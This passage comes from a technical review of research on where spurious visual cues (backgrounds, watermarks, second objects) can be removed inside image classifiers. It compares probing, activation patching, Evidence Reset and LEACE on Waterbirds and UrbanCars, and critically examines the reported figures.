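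The probes also had to choose among ten counts, which is harder than the main patching test, which involved only telling one from two. Each probe apparently had 750 training tokens with 768 numbers each, few enough for a linear classifier to fit the training set and still do badly on new images. These problems may explain some of the mismatch in the middle layers, but they can't explain the mismatch in the last layers, where the probes did well and copying object tokens had no effect.

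### Choosing where to suppress

A probe reads the count from an object's tokens best in one of the last layers, but replacing those tokens there does not make this network ignore the object. Editing at the first layer where probe accuracy on the class token passes 90% would also fail. Removing the object requires an early edit, because by the middle layers information about it has reached the tokens of other objects. In the last layers, an effective edit has to change the class token.

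A projection has to come before the computation that uses the concept, so placing it where the artefact is most distinct, as Anders and colleagues did, is not enough on its own. The direct way to choose the layer is to make the edit at several layers and measure the change in the logits on validation images.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports similar mismatches in models that handle both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, a probe along a single direction pointed to a wide range of layers (0 to 15) but did not single out layer 5, where interventions were most effective. In part of BAGEL, probes could read the information at some layers, but changing it along one direction had no effect.

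### From black squares to photographs

The counting experiment is good evidence that a concept can be read from a layer where editing it doesn't change the answer, but it provides little evidence about which layers to edit in a classifier of photographs. It used one trained network, and its objects never overlap or share a patch. The count is also the class the network has to predict, so a class token that holds the count holds the answer, whereas a spurious concept such as a band-aid is only one piece of evidence for an answer. The closest equivalent to a band-aid is object B, and replacing B's tokens worked only in the early layers.

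Copying a token replaces all 768 of its numbers, while most of the concept edits described so far lower the activation along one direction or in a few entries, often in every token. A concept edit could change the prediction in a late layer where copying one object's token does not, especially if the edit also changes the class token.

The result for late patch tokens also depends on the model having a class token. In a convolutional network that averages all positions before the final layer, every position can still affect the logits. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a language model takes the image encoder's output and states the number of stones in a picture. Replacing the encoder's output for three black stones with background noise always lowered the answer by exactly three. Here the model used the information that probes could read at the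 end of the image encoder.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) provide a closer test of a named concept in natural images. They pasted the outline of a microscope lens into some ISIC skin-lesion photographs and trained ten VGG-16 networks. One network's training images had no lens, and for the others the share of melanoma images with the lens ranged from 10% to 90%. Their method estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis.

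The network trained on images without the lens still encoded it in the early layers, because the test images contained it, but this encoding had largely disappeared by the fourth layer before the logits. In a network trained with the lens in 40% of melanomas, the encoding remained prominent all the way to the logits.

Linear probes did not separate these cases well. When Rane and colleagues made the lens more common among the melanomas in the test images, the probe's score for the lens rose in the late layers of the network trained without it, because the probe could partly predict the lens from the network's information about melanoma. Projecting out that probe's direction would therefore remove evidence of melanoma without changing how little this network used the lens. However, Rane and colleagues did not edit any activations, and an object absent from the training data can still affect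 a network, so their results do not prove that the lens had no effect.

Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026), in *Representation Is Not Reliance*, compared a network trained on data with a shortcut and one trained without it. They searched the first network for local visual patterns that had become predictive of the class, and found that the same patterns were also separable in the second. So in natural images too, a clearly separable pattern is poor evidence that a network relies on it. The patterns could be traced through the layers until the final stage, where the network averages over positions. Weakening them changed how much the predictions relied on them.

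### Shortcuts that build up over many layers

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, used retraining to find which layers contribute to a shortcut. They trained one network on clean data, where the spurious concept doesn't predict the class, and another on skewed data, where it almost always does. They combined the first $i$ blocks of one network with later blocks trained on the other kind of data, training all the blocks at the same time. They used the same clean test images throughout.

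If $\mathrm{er}$ is the error rate on those images, and the two labels give the training data for the first $i$ blocks and for the rest, the measures are

$$\mathrm{enc}_i = \mathrm{er}(\text{skewed}, \text{skewed}) - \mathrm{er}(\text{clean}, \text{skewed}),$$
$$\mathrm{fgt}_i = \mathrm{er}(\text{skewed}, \text{clean}) - \mathrm{er}(\text{clean}, \text{clean}).$$

The first measure, "encoding", is how much the early blocks lead later ones to rely on the shortcut. The second measure, "forgetting", is how much useful information the early blocks have lost, so that later blocks can't recover it even with clean data. The table shows how much each block of DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, adds to these measures, as a percentage of the total increase in error. Block 5 is the final linear layer.

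| Measure and spurious concept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, watermark (CIFAR-10) | 1.1 | 40.3 | 39.5 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Encoding, background (Waterbirds) | 1.2 | 19.1 | 30.3 | 24.6 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Encoding, gender (CelebA) | 2.0 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 18.5 | 58.9 | 7.2 |
| Forgetting, watermark (CIFAR-10) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 11.0 | 80.6 |
| Forgetting, background (Waterbirds) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 23.0 | 68.6 |
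| Forgetting, gender (CelebA) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 10.9 | 84.7 |

On Waterbirds, the skewed data raised the error from 2.0% to 19.9%. The last row for that dataset implies that training just the final layer on clean data would have lowered the error to about 8%, so most of the lost accuracy was recoverable from the activations just before the logits. Much of the information needed to identify the birds could still be read from those activations, but the final layer left part of it unused and relied on the background instead.

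The encoding rows show that different concepts enter the network at different depths. The watermark enters mainly in blocks 1 and 2, the background over blocks 1 to 4, and gender mostly in block 4. The three convolutional networks also encoded the watermark earlier than gender. Joseph and colleagues found a similar order in CLIP, where the best layers for suppressing backgrounds were earlier than those for hair colour. However, the spurious concept in their portraits was hair, whereas here it is gender.

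These figures describe how a shortcut forms during training, so they don't directly show where suppression would work in a finished network. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that the measures helped predict the effect of changing a block's learning rate or freezing all blocks but one, but not the effect of changing weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

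## How deep in the network a visual cue can still be removed

Huang and Chang could remove a black shape from a transformer's count by replacing the shape's tokens, but only in the early layers. *Inference Dynamics*, a preprint by Ruiqi Wang and Mingming Lu, applies the same kind of edit to composite photographs. They replace the activations at the location of a visual cue, one layer at a time through the whole network, and record the layer at which the replacement stops changing the answer.

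The edit defines a cue by a mask, the set of pixels the cue occupies, rather than by a concept direction. It therefore needs no probe, and it can't miss a part of the cue that the network encodes in an unexpected direction. But it also replaces everything else the network has computed at those positions.

The main tests use two datasets of composite pictures. In Waterbirds, the cue is the background, and 95% of the training birds appear on the background that matches their class. In UrbanCars, the classes are urban and country cars, and there are two cues, the background and a second object, each of which matches the class in 95% of the training pictures. Because the pictures are assembled from separate pieces, Wang and Lu can make a copy that differs in only one cue. They remove the second object by leaving it out and a background by replacing it with one of the opposite kind, so a water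 bird "without the water" is a water bird on land.

Wang and Lu run a picture and a copy without the cue through the same trained network. At one layer, they replace the original's activations at the cue's positions with the copy's, then let the remaining layers run. They test each layer separately, starting from unedited activations. A position counts as part of the cue if the cue covers at least a quarter of it, and a transformer's class token never counts. The networks are a ResNet-50, with 17 places to edit, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, with 13. Wang and Lu keep only the pairs in which the cue raises the predicted class's logit by at least 0.5, which is about half of all pairs.

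### Two measures for every layer

Locality is the share of the difference between the two runs that lies inside the mask. If $h^+_u$ and $h^-_u$ are the activations at position $u$ with and without the cue, and $M$ is the set of masked positions, then

$$L = \frac{\sum_{u \in M} \lVert h^+_u - h^-_u \rVert}{\sum_{u} \lVert h^+_u - h^-_u \rVert}.$$

If the differences add up to 3 inside the mask and 1 outside, locality is 0.75.

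Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect on the logit that the replacement undoes:

$$W = \frac{s(\text{original}) - s(\text{after replacement})}{s(\text{original}) - s(\text{copy})},$$

where $s$ is the logit of the class predicted for the original. Suppose the logit is 6 with the cue and 4 without it. If it is 5.6 after the replacement, the edit has undone 0.4 of a difference of 2, and withdrawability is 0.2.

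Wang and Lu call the cue "locked in" when withdrawability is 0.2 or less at three consecutive layers. They say locality has fallen when it is at most half its starting value at two consecutive layers.

### Control is usually lost past the middle

| | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locality falls before control is lost | 84.7% | 88.5% | 79.6% | 82.9% |
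| Lasting loss of control | 90.8% | 93.1% | 86.2% | 89.4% |
| Median depth of the loss (0 = first layer, 1 = last) | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The median depth up to which a visual cue can still be removed is about the seventh or eighth of twelve blocks in the transformer, and about the tenth or eleventh of sixteen in the ResNet-50. This depth varies between images. For Waterbirds in the transformer, the middle half of the cases falls between 0.50 and 0.65 of the network's depth. Two other datasets, Spawrious (dogs in different environments) and ImageNet-9, gave medians between 0.60 and 0.67.

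Neither replacing a random region of the same size nor replacing the background with another of the same kind produced this pattern. Replacing the area next to a cue had an intermediate effect. The curves therefore depend on the particular cue and its location, not merely on disturbing the activations.

As in the counting experiment, part of the transformer's result was certain in advance. Withdrawability has to be zero after the last block because the edit never replaces the class token. Its sharp drop several blocks earlier is the informative result.

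The percentages are weaker evidence about the order of the two declines than they appear, because the thresholds differ. Locality has to lose only half its value, while withdrawability has to fall from about 1 to 0.2. Even if both followed the same downward curve, locality would cross its threshold first. The percentages also cover only the pairs in which both declines occurred.

The background results are surprising given how much of the picture a background covers. Suppose a bird fills 40 of the transformer's 196 patches. The mask then covers the other 156, and locality starts near 1. Locality can fall to one half only if the bird patches and the class token change, on average, almost four times as much as the patches whose content was swapped.

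The ResNet-50 is similarly puzzling. It averages all positions before the final linear layer, so withdrawability at the last block is the masked positions' share of the change in the logit. If the bird fills 10 of the 49 positions there, a value of 0.2 means that those 10 positions account for 80% of the background's effect. This might happen if the network detects birds and the background influences those detections, but the claim needs a direct measurement. The same loss of control would be much less surprising for the small objects in UrbanCars.

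Other work supports the idea that information moves away from its original location in the image. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) examined a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet and ranked the patches by how closely they matched the class token. The best matches were mostly background. Masking more than half of the input patches, starting with the best matches, did not hurt accuracy, while starting with the worst matches lowered it by up to 60%. Because the background patches contributed so little, the paper suggests that they had picked up information about the object. Explaining Wang and Lu's Waterbirds results, however, would require information to move the other way, from the background to the object.

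*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) found that patch tokens keep their spatial information until the last layer, where activation patterns become fairly uniform across the image. A middle-layer patch can therefore still represent its own part of the image after its influence has spread elsewhere, so low locality doesn't mean that the cue has disappeared from the mask.

### A wider edit keeps control for longer

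If the mask covered every position and the class token, the edit would replace the entire state with the copy's. The network would then make the same prediction as it does for the copy, and withdrawability would be 1 at every layer. Control can therefore be lost only because some of the cue's influence lies outside the replaced region.

Wang and Lu widened the mask by one, two and four rings of positions, and for the ResNet-50 also tried a mask that grew with the area each position depends on. With wider masks, control was lost at later layers. The loss was still common with the widest masks, but these always left out at least 10% of the positions in the ResNet-50, and the class token in the transformer. Nobody yet knows how much of the loss would remain if the edit included the class token. Wang and Lu say that a broader edit might still work after the point where they report losing control.

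The depth also depends on the threshold. Averaged over both datasets and networks, it is 0.69 with the threshold at 0.1, 0.62 at 0.2 and 0.56 at 0.3. It also depends on how the copies are made. In 2,312 pictures, Wang and Lu compared swapping in the opposite kind of background with swapping in a background of any kind chosen at random. The two methods ranked the pictures by depth similarly (a correlation of 0.79), but their depths differed by more than a tenth of the network in about 40% of cases. The measure is therefore better for separating early cases from late ones than for identifying a particular layer.

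In models that combine images with text, the effect of an edit depends heavily on which tokens it covers. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that replacing activations at only the last token, a common choice in language models, did not work because visual information was spread over many image tokens. Replacing activations across the whole sequence gave very different results.

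An early edit can also fade if it changes too little of each token's activation. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) swapped a single direction in a vision transformer, one that indicates how far away parts of the scene are. After a swap at layer 1, only 12% of the effect remained one layer later. After a swap at layer 8, 76% remained at the next layer and 18% at layer 12. Later blocks seem to recompute the distance from the rest of the activation. Wang and Lu's early edits avoid this problem by replacing all the numbers at each masked position, which leaves later blocks little from which to rebuild the cue.

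### Choosing a layer for each picture

A copy without the cue is rarely available for a new photograph, so Wang and Lu train a second network, a "reset module", to fill in the masked activations from the ones around them. They call the whole method Evidence Reset. If a copy were available, there would be no need to search for a layer, because replacing the masked activations at the start of the network is almost the same as classifying the copy.

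The best place for this is a compromise. Very early activations contain little about the wider scene from which to fill the gap. In late layers, the cue's influence has left the mask. During training, where copies exist, the method therefore looks among the layers before the loss of control for the highest value of

$$(1 - L)\,W.$$

Suppose three successive layers have localities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and withdrawabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7. Their scores are 0.10, 0.36 and 0.49, so the third layer is the target because it has the highest score. A small selector network then learns to predict the target layer from the picture and the mask alone, and it can also predict that no edit should be made. The original classifier stays frozen, and the extra networks add 7 to 8% to its running time.

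The reset module learns to match the copy's activations under the mask, match the copy's final probabilities, and give the correct class. Because of the last two goals, it can learn activations that push the prediction toward the right answer, even if the network would not naturally compute them without the cue.

The table shows worst-group accuracy when every image is edited at the same depth and when the selector chooses the depth for each image. Without editing, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 74.6% for the ResNet-50 and 77.0% for the transformer.

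| Depth of the edit | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 87.6% | 88.5% | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.25 | 89.8% | 91.1% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| 0.50 | 90.3% | 91.8% | 72.1% | 74.9% |
| 0.67 | 89.1% | 90.7% | 70.8% | 73.9% |
| 0.83 | 85.7% | 87.8% | 66.5% | 69.4% |
| 0.92 | 81.9% | 83.6% | 61.7% | 64.8% |
| Chosen per picture | 93.1% | 94.5% | 76.0% | 78.6% |

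Editing in the middle of the network works best in all four columns, but the peak is broad. Moving the edit from a depth of 0.50 to 0.67, which is past the median depth at which control is lost in every case, lowers the result by only about a point. Even an edit at 0.92 beats no edit on Waterbirds by about seven points. The low values at 0.10 are probably due to the difficulty of filling the gap that early, since exact replacement works very well there.

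Compared with the best fixed layer, chosen on validation images, the selector raised worst-group accuracy from 91.4% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 73.9% to 77.3% on UrbanCars, averaged over the two networks. It beat the fixed layer in all twelve combinations of dataset, network and training run. A selector trained only to improve the final answer, without the measured target layers, still chose a layer for each picture but reached only 82.9% averaged over both datasets, against 82.7% for the best fixed layer and 85.6% for the full method. The measured trajectories therefore seem to contain useful information about where to edit.

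Wang and Lu also compared edits made before and after the point where control is lost for each picture. The best edit before that point gave a worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than the best edit after it. This gap probably overstates the effect of depth. They picked the best layer on each side using the true label and the copy, which aren't available for a new picture, and there are usually more layers to pick from on the early side. The reset module was also trained only on targets before each picture's point of lost control, so it would do worse after that point even if the cue were still fully removable.

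The share of edited predictions that were correct declined gradually around that point, from 94.1% one layer before it to 91.8% at the point itself and 87.1% three or more layers later.

The method also depends on a good mask. On Waterbirds, deleting patches that made up 40% of the mask lowered worst-group accuracy from 85.4% to 70.7%, whereas expanding the mask by up to the same amount lowered it only to 80.9%. When the right coverage is in doubt, a mask that is too large is therefore better than one that is too small. The starting value of 85.4% is odd because the main results give 93.8% for the same dataset with clean masks, and the preprint doesn't explain the difference.

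### Zeroing, averaging, erasing and replacing

The most useful experiment for comparing the edits in earlier sections applies them to the same pictures, masks and networks. To measure what is left of the cue, Wang and Lu use the edited prediction's distance from the copy's prediction:

$$\text{residue} = \frac{\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{edited}},\, p_{\text{copy}})}{\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{original}},\, p_{\text{copy}})}.$$

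JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A residue of 1 means the edit brought the prediction no closer to the copy's.

The residue differs from the percentage of the effect that remains, because for moderate changes the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference in probability. Suppose a two-class network gives "water bird" a probability of 0.9 on water and 0.5 on land. An edit that lowers the 0.9 to 0.7 undoes half of the change, but its residue is only 0.21.

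The next table shows averages over both datasets and both networks. "Probe" is a new linear probe's accuracy at detecting the cue just before the final layer, compared with 50% for guessing. "Usual cues" is accuracy on pictures whose cues agree with their class. "Local" edits change only the masked positions. The fixed layers are the ones that did best on validation images.

| Edit | Layer | Probe | Worst-group accuracy | Residue | Usual cues |
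|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.4% | 61.8% | 1.00 | 98.2% |
| Zero | fixed | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0.47 | 95.1% |
| Training-set average | fixed | 69.3% | 80.6% | 0.38 | 95.8% |
| INLP, local | fixed | 51.8% | 81.8% | 0.31 | 96.0% |
| LEACE, local | fixed | 50.9% | 82.6% | 0.28 | 96.2% |
| LEACE, everywhere | fixed | 50.4% | 82.1% | 0.27 | 95.4% |
| Matched states | fixed | 55.2% | 84.2% | 0.19 | 96.6% |
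| Reset module | fixed | 57.0% | 82.7% | 0.29 | 96.5% |
| Reset module | per picture | 53.7% | 85.6% | 0.16 | 96.9% |
| Matched states | per picture | 51.9% | 87.5% | 0.07 | 97.1% |

Zeroing did better than no edit on every measure except accuracy with the usual cues. But it was the worst of the edits on every measure, which supports the objection that zero is not a neutral value. Using the training-set average worked better, though that average is the same for every picture. Matched states, which fit the rest of the scene, were the best edit at a fixed layer.

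LEACE hid the cue almost completely from linear probes but left a residue of 0.28, compared with 0.16 for Evidence Reset. Wang and Lu take this as evidence that a cue can still influence the answer after becoming unreadable. That is possible, since neither INLP nor LEACE guards against nonlinear traces or traces that have moved outside the mask.

But some of the residue also comes from how the copies were made. For backgrounds, the copy shows the opposite kind, while an erasing method is meant to make the two kinds indistinguishable. In the example above, perfect erasure might give a probability of 0.7, halfway between water and land, and would score 0.21 even with no background influence left. The measure favours matched states and the reset module because they target the copy's prediction. Removing the second object in UrbanCars avoids this problem because the copy only lacks the object,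 but the table doesn't report the cues separately.

Worst-group accuracy is a fairer basis for comparison. On that measure, local LEACE did about as well as the reset module at a fixed layer (82.6% against 82.7%), so most of Evidence Reset's advantage over LEACE seems to come from choosing the layer separately for each picture. Nobody has tried LEACE with a layer chosen that way. LEACE needs labels for the cue but no matched pictures.

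Applying LEACE everywhere instead of only under the mask made the cue slightly harder to read but lowered accuracy on pictures with the usual cues by 0.8 points. One would expect this drop, because LEACE then projects a direction out of the bird or the car as well as the background.

There is also reason for some caution about the residue figures. An unedited prediction has a residue of 1 by definition, and the table shows it as 1, but the preprint's main results list 0.89 for the unedited networks on Waterbirds and 0.92 on UrbanCars.

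### When one cue goes and another stays

Li and colleagues, who introduced UrbanCars in 2023, warned that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another. Wang and Lu report this effect when they corrected only one of the two cues. In 11.8% of cases, the residue of the other cue rose by more than 0.05. On average, correcting the background raised the object's residue from 1.00 to 1.05, and correcting the object raised the background's to 1.04.

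These rises are small, and the residue is a poor measure of this kind of reliance. Wang and Lu calculate the object's residue after a background edit by comparing the edited prediction with the prediction for a copy that lacks the object but keeps the background. Suppose the probability of "urban car" is 0.95 for the original, 0.82 without the object, and 0.38 after the background edit. The edited prediction is farther from 0.82 than the original was, so the object's residue rises, even though the object may contribute as much to the logit as before. A better test would be to edit the background in pictures with and without the object, and check whether the object makes more difference than it did before the edit.

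*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) comes closer to measuring reliance directly. It swaps one cue in an UrbanCars picture and counts how often a ResNet-50's prediction changes. After ordinary training, swapping the background changed 22.9% of predictions and swapping the object changed 18.0%. After training with the paper's own method and a hand-made list, the rates were 1.0% and 0.3%. Both rates also fell under the other training methods for which the paper reports them, though in most cases by much less. These methods train the network instead of editing one cue in a finished one, so the results don't rule out the kind of shift Wang and Lu describe, but they show that it isn't inevitable.

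The two cues strongly reinforce each other. In the same ResNet-50, accuracy fell by 8.3 points when only the background conflicted with the class, by 10.1 when only the object did, and by 61.4 when both did. Removing one cue can therefore prevent much of the accuracy loss when both conflict, even if the network relies on the other as much as before.

In Wang and Lu's networks, correcting only the background raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 47.7% to 68.1%, and correcting only the object raised it to 65.8%. Both figures are lower than the 77.3% in the main results, which was calculated on groups defined only by the class and the corrected cue. Each of those groups includes both pictures in which the other cue helps and pictures in which it misleads. When each of the eight combinations of class, background and object is its own group, correcting one cue does no better than GroupDRO,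 a training method that minimises the error of the worst group and reached 68.9%.

Correcting both cues worked better, and the choice of layer mattered again. One edit covering both cues at a single layer reached 78.3%. Two edits in the same run, each at its own layer, reached 80.1% with the background first and 79.2% with the object first. Wang and Lu suggest that the background comes first because it covers more of the picture and affects the wider context earlier. The 0.9-point difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, so the order may not matter much.

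Accuracy on pictures with the usual cues fell from 98.3% to 96.2% in the better of the two sequences. *Peel, Don't Whack* reports a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% for its method, far higher than any of these edits achieved. However, its ordinarily trained ResNet-50 started much lower, at 20.0%, compared with 45.8% for Wang and Lu's. Part of the difference in starting accuracy may arise because Wang and Lu kept the version of each network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images.
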